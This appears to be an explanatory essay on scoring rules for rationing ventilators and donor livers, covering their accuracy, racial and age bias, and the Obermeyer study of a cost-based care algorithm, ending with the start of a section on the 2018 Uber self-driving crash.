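Suppose three ventilators are free and five new patients each need one, with scores of 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The patient with a 9 does not get one, and a lottery picks three of the other four. The patient with a 2 therefore has the same 75% chance of getting a ventilator as the patient with a 7.

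Other states convert the SOFA score to points, add more points for other illnesses, and treat the patients with the fewest points first.

| Rule | SOFA scores worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points | Other illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| New York (2015) | up to 7, 8–11, 12 or more (three bands only) | Not counted |
| Maryland (2021) | up to 8, 9–11, 12–14, 15 or more | 3 points if death is likely within a year |
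| Pennsylvania (2020–21) | up to 5, 6–8, 9–11, 12 or more | 4 points if severe |
| Colorado (2020) | up to 5, 6–9, 10–12, 13 or more | Points from an index that also counts age |

These extra points can offset a large difference in SOFA score. Under Maryland's rule, a patient with a SOFA score of 5 and a probably fatal illness gets 1 + 3 = 4 points, the same as an otherwise healthy patient with a SOFA score of 20. Which patients miss out therefore depends on the rule. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) applied two guidelines to the same pre-pandemic records in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*. One guideline put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest priority band and the other put 8.9% there, and the two groups were largely different patients.

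### Accuracy and ties

Jezmir and colleagues tested New York's rule and a version of Colorado's on the records of 2,272 adults with COVID-19 at 68 hospitals, all of whom were put on a ventilator on their first day in intensive care. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a rule gives a worse score to a randomly chosen patient who died within 28 days than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect rule gives 1. New York's rule got 0.61, the SOFA score without bands got 0.64, and the version of Colorado's rule got 0.67.

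Some of the same researchers also ran all four states' rules on 64 patients at a single hospital. Colorado's rule got 0.66, New York's 0.56, Pennsylvania's 0.53 and Maryland's 0.49, compared with 0.69 for the plain score. Only 18 patients died, so the figures are too uncertain to rank the states, but they show no sign that adding points for other illnesses reliably helps.

Most patients who need a ventilator fall in New York's top priority band, so the rule often cannot rank one above another. Jezmir and colleagues drew random groups of five patients competing for one ventilator. New York's rule produced a tie for first place in 94% of the groups, compared with 42% for Colorado's, which takes a list of illnesses into account. Among groups that included both survivors and people who died, New York's rule, with a lottery to break ties, picked a survivor 61% of the time, and Colorado's did so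 70% of the time. Breaking New York's ties in favour of younger patients raised its figure to 71%, about the same as Colorado's.

### Lives saved and life-years saved

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) compared five triage rules with a lottery, using records of 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. A third of the patients had COVID-19, and about 73% survived.

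In the main simulation, the researchers paired patients at random, with one ventilator per pair, and used the triage rule to decide who got it. That patient lived or died as in the real record, and the other was assumed to die. They ran this 1,000 times for each rule and counted the lives saved beyond what a lottery would save. To calculate life-years, they used US life tables to estimate how long each survivor would live, adjusting for other illnesses. The table gives results per 1,000 patients, and the last three columns show lives saved per 1,000 patients within each group.

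| Rule | Lives | Life-years | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado | 26.3 | 2,681 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Plain SOFA | 16.6 | 842 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York | 13.1 | 409 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland | 8.5 | 423 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

The two rules with wide SOFA bands did worst. Herington and colleagues suggest that these rules have too few bands to tell patients apart, which fits the ties that Jezmir and colleagues found. Maryland's three-point penalty may also have moved the wrong patients down the list. The researchers had to use a score based on diagnosis codes in place of a doctor's judgement that death was likely within a year. In these records, patients with higher scores had slightly better odds of survival, after adjusting for age and SOFA.

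In this simulation, rules that saved more lives also saved more life-years, although much writing on triage assumes that a hospital must choose between the two. The only exception was that Maryland's rule saved slightly more life-years than New York's, a difference small enough to be chance. Lives and life-years rose together because younger patients were more likely to survive and also had longer to live. Of patients under 25, 93% survived, compared with 50% of those over 85. A hospital that switched from New York's rule to Colorado's would have saved more lives and more life-years.

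This result concerns totals, and the two goals can still conflict in a particular case, such as a choice between a 25-year-old with a 20% chance of survival and a 75-year-old with an 80% chance. It also depends on how crude the rules are. A rule with perfect foresight could have saved about 100 more lives per 1,000 than the lottery, since both patients would have died in only 7.5% of pairs, but the best simulated rule saved only 29 more. Rules this far from the limit leave plenty of room to improve both totals, but with a much better predictor of survival, improving one might again mean reducing the other.

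The rules that favour the young helped Black and Hispanic patients most, because their average ages were 56 and 53, compared with 64 for white patients. New York's rule came closest to helping all three groups equally. According to the paper's abstract, the same is true of Maryland's rule, but the results include a small, statistically significant gap. Herington and colleagues argue that choosing New York's rule for the sake of equality would be levelling down, because Black and Hispanic patients would lose a great deal for little benefit to white patients. This is convincing if the alternative is the plain SOFA score, which saves 25 more Black patients per 1,000 than New York's rule and about one fewer white patient. It is less convincing if the alternative is the youngest-first rule, which saves nine fewer white patients per 1,000.

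All these differences shrink when the shortage is mild. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, the youngest-first rule saved only about 5 more lives per 1,000 than the lottery.

### A replay of New York's first surge

Herington and colleagues left out reassessment, the last step of New York's rule. Walsh and colleagues included it by replaying the spring 2020 surge in one New York City hospital system day by day. They assumed that rationing would begin when patients needed more than 250 ventilators. Under that assumption, the crisis lasted about 15 days and involved 674 patients.

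In an average run, 164 patients were refused a ventilator or lost one, and about 95% of them were already on a ventilator when the rule took it away. Philosophers find this kind of rationing the hardest to justify. In reality, 44.4% of the 164 patients had survived, compared with 34.8% of the new patients who received the reallocated machines. The difference is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (*P* = 0.06), but it is the opposite of what a rule intended to save the most lives should produce.

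The problem was mostly in the blue band, where the rule chose at random. The band included patients with very high scores, but also many who had been on a ventilator for at least a week and were not improving enough to satisfy the rule. This second group made up 45.5% of the patients who lost out, and 60.6% of the group had survived. Walsh and colleagues then split the blue band into three by current SOFA score. More patients lost out (188), but only 25.3% of them had survived, so the number of survivors who lost out fell from 73 to about 47. The researchers designed and tested this change on the same patients, so it may work less well for others.

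### When a score understates a patient's prospects

The kidney part of SOFA relies on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Chronic kidney disease can keep creatinine high for years. Suppose a patient's chronic kidney disease adds 3 points to their score before any new illness, and pneumonia adds 6. The total of 9 puts the patient in New York's yellow band, whereas the pneumonia alone would have put them in the red band. Kidney disease may lower the chance of survival, but the score counts stable kidney disease the same as sudden kidney failure.

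Black Americans have higher rates of chronic kidney disease, so counting kidney points in triage scores could put them at a disadvantage. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) examined 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The median score was 4 for both Black and white patients, but Black patients died less often than white patients with the same score. In Pennsylvania's top priority band, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. Among patients with the same number of kidney points, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death. Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average, but a smaller gap in deaths remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

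Two studies of COVID-19 patients in the Yale health system support this. Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021), in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, analysed 2,320 patients at five hospitals. Black patients had higher odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more within a day of admission, while Hispanic patients did not. Roy and colleagues (2021), in *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, found scores of 6 or more in 19% of Black patients and 13% of white patients, but in-hospital deaths did not differ significantly. This would fit a score that overstates Black patients' risk, although the study could have missed a real difference in deaths. The two studies are not fully independent because they drew on the same health system.

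*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) examined 498 intensive-care patients whom hospitals had scored during a real surge, in case rationing became necessary. Black patients were nearly twice as likely as all other patients to be placed in the lowest priority group. Giving points for other illnesses can introduce a further error. In the study by Jezmir and colleagues, Colorado's rule had an AUC of 0.68 for white patients and 0.62 for Black patients, while New York's rule showed no significant difference.

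These results seem to conflict with those from Rochester, where most rules favoured Black patients, and with the replay in New York City, where the rule did not appear to worsen disparities. This is partly because hospitals serve different populations. Herington and colleagues suspect that poorer Black and Hispanic patients more often went to the other large hospital system in the Rochester area. The studies also measure two different things, how often each group receives ventilators and how accurately the rule predicts each group's survival. A rule can give Black and white patients ventilators at the same rate and still underestimate Black patients' chances of survival, in which case an accurate rule would have given Black patients more ventilators.

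Missing test results cause the opposite error, because hospitals usually count them as normal. In the New York City replay, 30.7% of new patients in the red band had no data for at least three of the six parts of the score. Only 20% of these patients survived, about the same as in the blue band.

### Proposed repairs and their cost in lives

Colorado changed the kidney part of its score in 2021 to reduce racial bias. Herington and colleagues tested the earlier version, so their figures do not show how the change would affect the number of lives saved. Jezmir and colleagues tried a narrower change, removing kidney disease from Colorado's list of other illnesses so that the score would not count it twice. The AUC stayed at 0.67 overall and rose from 0.61 to 0.62 among the 332 patients with kidney disease, so this change had very little effect on accuracy, even for those patients.

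Adding age makes a bigger difference. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, used records of 7,660 patients at 22 Midwestern hospitals, selected so that 90% had COVID-19. Their score is

0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

and lower scores get priority. A 38-year-old with a SOFA score of 12 gets 17.2, and a 78-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 gets 19.6. The younger patient therefore goes first, although New York's rule would put that patient in the bottom band and the older one in the top band. In the ten hospitals that the researchers kept aside for testing, the AUC was 0.62 with age, 0.54 for SOFA alone and 0.51 for New York's bands. SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 and 14% of those over 80 would die, when the true figures were 5% and 31%.

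Using age did much less to correct the racial error. Among Black patients in the test hospitals, 12.0% died, while SOFA predicted 13.6% and the new score 13.4%. The benefit of using age may also depend on the emergency. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (2024) found that age predicted deaths better than SOFA among 2,648 COVID-19 patients, but SOFA did better among 75,601 intensive-care patients treated before the pandemic. Many states have removed age from their triage rules anyway, following federal civil-rights guidance.

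Another repair corrects for neighbourhood disadvantage. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Pittsburgh guideline that takes a point off for patients in deprived areas. A patient from such an area with a SOFA score of 10 ranks level with a patient from elsewhere with a score of 7. If SOFA overstates the first patient's risk, the correction could save lives. If SOFA is accurate, fewer patients would be expected to survive, and the reason for the correction is instead to make up for earlier disadvantage. The paper sets out how to test the guideline but leaves the survival results for a later publication, so its effect is still unknown.

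The number of lives lost by using a lottery is easier to estimate, because Herington and colleagues compared every other rule with one. With one ventilator for every two patients, a lottery saved about 363 people per 1,000. It would save 8.5 fewer people per 1,000 than Maryland's rule, 13.1 fewer than New York's, and 29.1 fewer than youngest-first. Someone who thinks that everyone should have an equal chance could reasonably accept the two smaller losses, especially since New York's rule already relies heavily on drawing lots.

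The lottery in the 2026 paper is redrawn every day among all patients who need a ventilator. If one in ten patients lost the draw each day, someone who needed a ventilator for 12 days, the median in the New York City crisis, would have only a 28% chance of keeping it throughout. A single draw on arrival would avoid this, but it would leave ventilators with patients who had stopped benefiting from them.

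### The case for predicting survival anyway

Defenders of scores can argue that any rule that aims to save the most lives must predict who will survive. Without a score, doctors would still make predictions, but these would be harder to check. Walsh and colleagues, who criticise New York's rule, still think that an objective score makes decisions more consistent and transparent and may spare doctors some distress. Even a weak predictor can be useful. In Rochester, the plain SOFA score saved 16.6 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery.

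This is a good argument for using some prediction, but it does not justify New York's bands, which were barely better than chance in the hospitals where Hermsen and colleagues tested them. The researchers want future models to treat the parts of SOFA separately or drop the score. They accept that health agencies are unlikely to adopt complicated machine-learning models for triage while people find them hard to understand and trust.

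Nobody knows how closely staff would follow any of these rules under pressure. Walsh and colleagues mention just one case of ventilator rationing in New York City in spring 2020, and none of the 22 hospitals in the Midwestern study activated its crisis standards. The Rochester and New York City simulations also assume that everyone refused a ventilator dies. That assumption would be less safe for the wider group that Hermsen and colleagues studied, because some of those patients needed only high-flow or face-mask oxygen.

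Simulations that pair patients at random also leave out how long each patient needs the ventilator. In the New York City crisis, a quarter of patients needed one for five days or less and another quarter for 25 days or more. One long stay can therefore take up ventilator time that could have been used to treat several other people. Refusing the sickest patients may free little capacity, since those in the lowest bands studied by Wunsch and colleagues typically spent only two or three days on a ventilator.

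The 2026 platform deals with some of these problems. It follows 2,365 patients through the New York City surge and applies eight strategies, including a lottery and first come, first served. It counts the free ventilators each day and reassesses patients repeatedly where a rule calls for it. It also tests the effect of assuming that 10% or 30% of the patients who survived in reality, but lost out on a ventilator in the simulation, would have lived without one.

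## Records of medical scores in use: the UK liver scheme and a US care programme

Hospitals rarely had to use the pandemic triage rules, so researchers could only estimate what the rules would have done. Donor livers are always scarce, and since March 2018 the UK has used a formula to decide who is offered many of them. The scheme's records cover who received a liver, who kept waiting and who died. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, counted 781 patients on the UK liver list in its report for 2024–25.

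### How the liver scheme works

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre generally chose the patient it thought needed one most. A working group began looking for a better system in November 2013. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group's task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it.

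The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, sets out the arguments for and against ranking patients by urgency (*need*), by survival after the transplant (*utility*) or by how much the transplant improves survival (*benefit*). Most national schemes rank by need, which doctors can predict fairly well, but the sickest patients may not live as long with the new liver. Ranking by utility gains more years of life from each liver, but more of the sickest patients die waiting, and doctors find survival after a transplant hard to predict. Benefit is a compromise between the two, but it is the hardest goal to check because it depends on predicting survival both with and without a transplant.

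Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe how the scheme's designers compared the three. They used national records to build one model of survival on the waiting list, called M1, and another of survival after a transplant, called M2. They then simulated the allocation of livers among patients whose records they had not used to build the models, ranking them by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the two combined. After comparing deaths on the waiting list and total life-years, they chose the combination, which became the *Transplant Benefit Score* (TBS):

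TBS = M2 − M1

Each score applies to one patient and one donor liver, so a patient's score changes with every donor. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, disease and blood-test results, and six about the donor.

Patients with sudden liver failure come first for a donated liver, followed by several other priority groups. A computer then chooses at random between two lists. It has a 90% chance of choosing the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and a 10% chance of choosing the list for people with "variant syndromes", whose suffering a forecast of survival may miss. One such patient could hardly sleep because of severe itching. The variant list ranks patients by waiting time. On the main list, the computer leaves out anyone whose blood group doesn't match or whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg, and ranks the rest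 by TBS. If a patient's doctors decline the liver, the next patient gets the offer.

The score covers only livers from brain-dead donors. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby transplant centre, and doctors there choose the recipient. These livers are about twice as likely to fail. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, UK surgeons carried out 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. Patients ranked by the TBS received 2,389 of these livers, just over a third, not counting a few months in 2020 when the pandemic interrupted the scheme.

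### Five years of survival, counted in days

Published accounts differ on what M1 and M2 predict. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the algorithm predicts each patient's likelihood of surviving for five years. The British Liver Trust describes benefit both as extra days of life and as a better chance of being alive in five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* methods paper from November 2021 uses the phrase "five year survival", which could refer to either measure.

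The two measures can rank patients differently. Suppose two patients would both be certain to live for more than five years with a new liver. Without it, one would die in 30 days and the other in four and a half years. The transplant raises each patient's chance of being alive in five years from 0% to 100%, so a score based on that chance would rank them equally. A score based on days lived within the five years would rank the first patient higher, because that patient gains 1,796 days and the second gains 183.

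Actual scores are typically in the hundreds or above a thousand, which is reasonable for a number of days but impossible for a probability. The TBS is therefore the predicted number of extra days that a patient will live during the next five years, up to a maximum of 1,826.

A modelling study published in 2024 calculated scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. It used synthetic data for some of the inputs. The table gives the median for each age group. UKELD is the UK End-stage Liver Disease score, a measure of severity based on blood tests.

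| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| TBS | 1,317 | 706 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD, but the older patients' median TBS was nearly twice as high. (The median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians, so the figures do not subtract exactly.) Almost all of the gap comes from M1, the forecast without a transplant, where the younger patients' median was 598 days longer. With a transplant, the medians were 26 days apart. Most people survive for five years after a transplant, so a forecast capped at five years is close to the maximum for nearly everyone.

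Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, even though it was adopted mainly to include survival after the transplant. M2 is also poor at ranking patients by how long they will live. The methods paper reports its C-statistic, the equivalent of the AUC for survival forecasts, on which guessing again gets 0.5. The original versions of M2 got 0.62 for patients without cancer and 0.70 for those with it, and the simplified versions from 2021 got 0.60 for both.

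The five-year limit can reverse the order of two patients. In an invented example, an older patient would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one, and a younger patient would live 3 years without and 35 with.

| Period counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| 20 years | 11 years | 17 years |
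| Whole lifetime | 11 years | 32 years |

Doubling the period to ten years would not help the younger patient. The order changes only after 14 years, by which time the older patient would have died even with the transplant. The period would therefore need to be much longer for the score to reflect the decades that a young person could gain.

### Longer waits for younger patients

A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. As Narayanan and colleagues report, the group pointed out that the limit undercounts what younger patients stand to gain, and that people who die young lose more years of life. The designers had chosen five years because data were readily available for that period but not for longer ones.

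The records offer limited evidence for even a five-year forecast of survival on the waiting list, because most people receive a transplant, die or otherwise leave the list within two years. Transplants also tend to go to the patients closest to death, so data from those who remain make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians tried to correct for this by giving more weight to remaining patients who resembled those who had left for a transplant. For the 2021 update, they replaced the basic survival curve for the waiting list with an estimate that drew on other registries. A lifetime forecast would need many more assumptions of this kind.

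That is a good reason to distrust a precise lifetime score, but it does not justify treating all survival after five years as worthless. Herington and colleagues estimated life-years for ventilator patients from ordinary life tables, adjusted for other illnesses. An equally rough estimate might measure a 30-year-old's gain from a new liver better than a five-year cap does.

Waiting times changed in the direction the patient group had feared. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than people over 60. By 2023 the gap was 156 days. The gap had grown about fourfold, but the headline wrongly says that young people wait four times longer.

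One of the younger patients was Sarah Meredith, who was 31 and needed a liver because of a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. She joined the list in July 2021 and moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital, but two years later she was still waiting. Narayanan and colleagues summarise a November 2023 *Financial Times* investigation of her case. Meredith found out by accident that a score determined her place in the queue, and her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Her doctors could not override the score, and although a national panel hears appeals about admission to the waiting list, she could not appeal against her position on it. She later found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and used it to see how much her age counted against her.

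Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest he overstated this. Many younger patients could reach a score that made an offer likely, but only with a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease. Some older patients could reach it with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. The scores used in the United States and by Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, favoured neither age group.

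Trivedi added that patients found the bias particularly unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it in childhood, whereas older patients' illness was more often linked to habits such as drinking. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, made a similar point to BBC News about his younger patients, and wanted them to have the same opportunity as other age groups. This complaint is separate from the one about the five-year limit, because even a perfect forecast of lifetime gain would not include how someone became ill. Many older patients also have liver disease unrelated to alcohol.

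Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the scheme by saying that its priority must be to prevent deaths on the waiting list. This defence is serious because death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups after the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. If older people die sooner than younger people with the same UKELD score, more of them will die waiting under a score that ignores age.

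According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* web page, the scheme was expected to increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers as well as prevent those deaths. The two aims conflict when an older patient will die sooner without a liver and a younger one will live much longer with it. A five-year score nearly always favours the older patient in such cases, without anyone having to say that waiting-list deaths matter more than life-years.

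### A model in which cancer lengthened life

The scheme also went wrong for people with liver cancer, and few people would defend the result. M1 predicted that patients with cancer would live *longer* on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it. A longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the TBS. In an invented example, a patient with an M2 of 1,600 days and an M1 of 700 days has a score of 900. If recording a tumour raised M1 to 1,200, the score would fall to 400.

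Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to the problem in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the TBS in the scheme's first three years, excluding the pandemic interruption.

The designers built separate models for patients with and without cancer. According to the methods paper, the original M1 drew on complete records from 3,859 registrations without cancer and 660 with it. The cancer patients' livers were generally working much better. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that a failing liver cannot clear, was 21 compared with 57, and 96% of them were living at home, compared with 83% of the others. Adjusting for blood tests within each model does not make the two models agree, because each had its own baseline survival curve. The cancer curve was based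 on especially little data after two years, and the position of both curves varied greatly with the year of registration that the statisticians used as their starting point.

Narayanan and colleagues note that the models are simple enough for a person to read, which is often recommended as protection against absurd results. Readability didn't help here because no single number in either model was obviously wrong, and the problem appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models.

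Members of the scheme's monitoring committee had noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and in November 2019 the health service's liver advisory group agreed to set up a unit to examine new estimates. The revised score came into use nearly three years later, on 4 October 2022. By comparison, when an untested software change disrupted the list of patients to be offered livers in September 2019, staff removed the change after eight days. Revising a model is harder than fixing a programming mistake because it means deciding who should get fewer livers so that others can have more.

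Before choosing the revision, the unit ran 14 simulations of the scheme's first full year, which had 1,194 registrations and 559 donors. It counted deaths, life-years and how often a cancer patient ranked first. If a patient had received a liver in reality but not in the simulation, nobody could know when that patient would have died without it, so the researchers used M1 to estimate the date. They also used M1 and M2 to predict much of the survival that they counted. The simulations therefore partly tested the models against their own predictions, like the driving tests that measured a planner's success by the same risk estimates it was minimising.

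The health service adjusted the scheme again in May 2023, when it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, a factor that had been statistically significant in the new models. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission, seven patient organisations were still asking whether the 2022 change had had its intended effect for people with cancer.

### Whether the scheme has saved lives

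Allen and colleagues give the main evidence in the scheme's favour. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly from the period before, and people who joined the list lived longer. Survival after a transplant did not get worse, although it might have been expected to if more livers were going to sicker patients. Several of the researchers helped to design or run the scheme, but waiting-list deaths are hard to misjudge.

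Later figures are less encouraging. Among adults who joined the list between March 2014 and March 2017, before the scheme, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since the scheme began, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year they joined. Within two years of joining, the share was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Some years were therefore clearly better than before the scheme, and at least one was slightly worse. Survival at 90 days and one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

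The supply of livers has deteriorated, so these figures do not show that the score has stopped working. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported in a letter to a coroner that the pool of potential donors in 2024–25 was 18% smaller than before the pandemic, and that the share of families agreeing to donation had fallen from 68% to 59%. Donors were also older and heavier. The pandemic temporarily closed four of the adult transplant centres in the winter of 2020–21. Any scheme would have lost more patients under these conditions. The early success is hard to attribute to the scheme for the same reason, because other things also changed between the two periods compared.

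One of those changes came with the scheme itself. When the UK adopted the TBS in 2018, it also moved from regional to national sharing of livers. Under the old system, a very sick patient in Newcastle could miss a liver that went to a less urgent patient in London because the donor had died there. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing may explain much of the fall in deaths. They also suggest that the TBS may measure need better than the older formula did. If either explanation is right, the forecast of survival after a transplant, which distinguishes benefit from need, contributed little to the fall.

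The before-and-after records cannot distinguish between these explanations, because no region kept the old score while sharing livers nationally. Simulations can apply every rule to the same national list. In Allen and colleagues' simulations, the combined score did better than need alone, but the small differences in M2 between patients suggest the advantage is unlikely to be large. A needs-based score with national sharing might therefore have saved nearly as many lives, and would have been easier to explain to patients like Meredith.

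### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a full review of the scheme in 2024 and consulted patients in the spring of 2025. The seven organisations in the joint submission wanted the score to include quality of life and years gained beyond the five-year limit. They included accounts from people who had waited for a liver. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, was too ill by the second year to do anything except nap on the sofa. If only days of survival are counted, those years count as a success because the patient was alive throughout.

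The committee presented draft recommendations that September. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement, a response to the draft, gives the main ones. (The charity supports people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors usually diagnose in people's twenties or thirties.) The draft proposed:

- a score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors that UKELD leaves out
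- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- an appeals process for patients who think their priority is wrong
- extra points for certain diagnoses that the standard score would undervalue
- a calculator with which patients and doctors could work out a score

The TBS already measures mostly need, which it defines as the risk of dying within five years, and age strongly affects that forecast. The draft would replace the TBS with a needs-based score that also counts how ill a patient is and how badly the illness affects daily life. This would probably help younger patients, who are as ill as older ones by UKELD. However, PSC Support agrees with the committee that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting, so the new score could introduce another proxy that is harder to measure than survival.

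Narayanan and colleagues describe three remedies for the bias against younger patients: collecting better data, leaving age out of the score, or keeping the forecast and adding a constraint so that the ages of recipients roughly match what society thinks fair. They dislike leaving age out, because removing a sensitive input often fails to remove a bias and can make it worse. Other inputs, such as the type of liver disease, partly indicate age. The constraint would address the bias directly, but someone would have to decide what share of livers each age group should get. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group would inevitably disadvantage another.

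The review was complete by December 2025. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about cancer patients, so one of the score's published critics is now helping to replace it. The health service had not switched by summer 2026, when its web page still described the TBS as the scoring system.

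Patients have some reason to worry about delay because, according to PSC Support, the draft review acknowledged that the health service had not made some changes to the scheme more than five years after they were agreed. The charity therefore wants transplant centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system has proved fair. It calls this arrangement, which gives doctors some scope to shorten waits, a lifeline for some people with the disease. This discretion informally corrects the score, but the patients it helps receive a riskier organ.

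### Medical cost as a proxy for need

The best-known case of a medical score with the wrong target comes from the United States. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues described it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), which Narayanan and colleagues recommend as the classic paper on the subject. The paper examined commercial software that chose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as specially trained nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, software of this kind was applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

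The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It used the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores were automatically considered for the programme, and doctors were asked about others in roughly the top half.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 with the patients' later costs and medical records. The score predicted cost about equally well for the two groups, but it was badly biased as a guide to health. At the threshold for automatic consideration, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse results than white patients with the same score on several tests, including those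 for diabetes and blood pressure.

This happened because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting treatment. The software correctly predicted the lower spending and so gave Black patients lower priority for extra care. An audit that only compared predicted with actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

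To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced the healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same hospital data with different target variables. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, 26.7% were. The inputs and the patients were the same, so the difference came from the target. (These shares cannot be compared directly with the 46.5%, which came from exchanging individual patients and not from a new forecast.)

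Cost is a reasonable target if the aim is to save money, as some managers may have wanted. Even then, avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, would be a better target than total costs, because extra nursing cannot save money on care that the patient needs anyway. The number of chronic illnesses is also a proxy. It counts mild and severe conditions alike, and a person who seldom sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. If Black patients had more unrecorded illness, the true gap was larger than the study found.

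The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it then tested a score that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients with the same score as White patients by 84%. The test used existing records, so it does not show how many more Black patients later received extra care. In October 2019, New York State's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and told the company to stop using the tool unless it could show that the tool was not discriminatory. In 2021 Obermeyer and others published a guide for organisations that want to check their own software. The method is to write down what each score ought to predict, then compare that with what it actually predicts for each group of patients.

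## Investigations of self-driving car incidents

After a serious incident, investigators can often replay a self-driving car's logs and see what its software was doing second by second. Two US federal bodies do much of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause and makes non-binding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can demand a recall. Their files describe a particular rule, what the company intended it to do, and what happened on the road, but seldom discuss objectives directly.

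### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's final report of November 2019, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, with plenty of room to stop from about 44 mph. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

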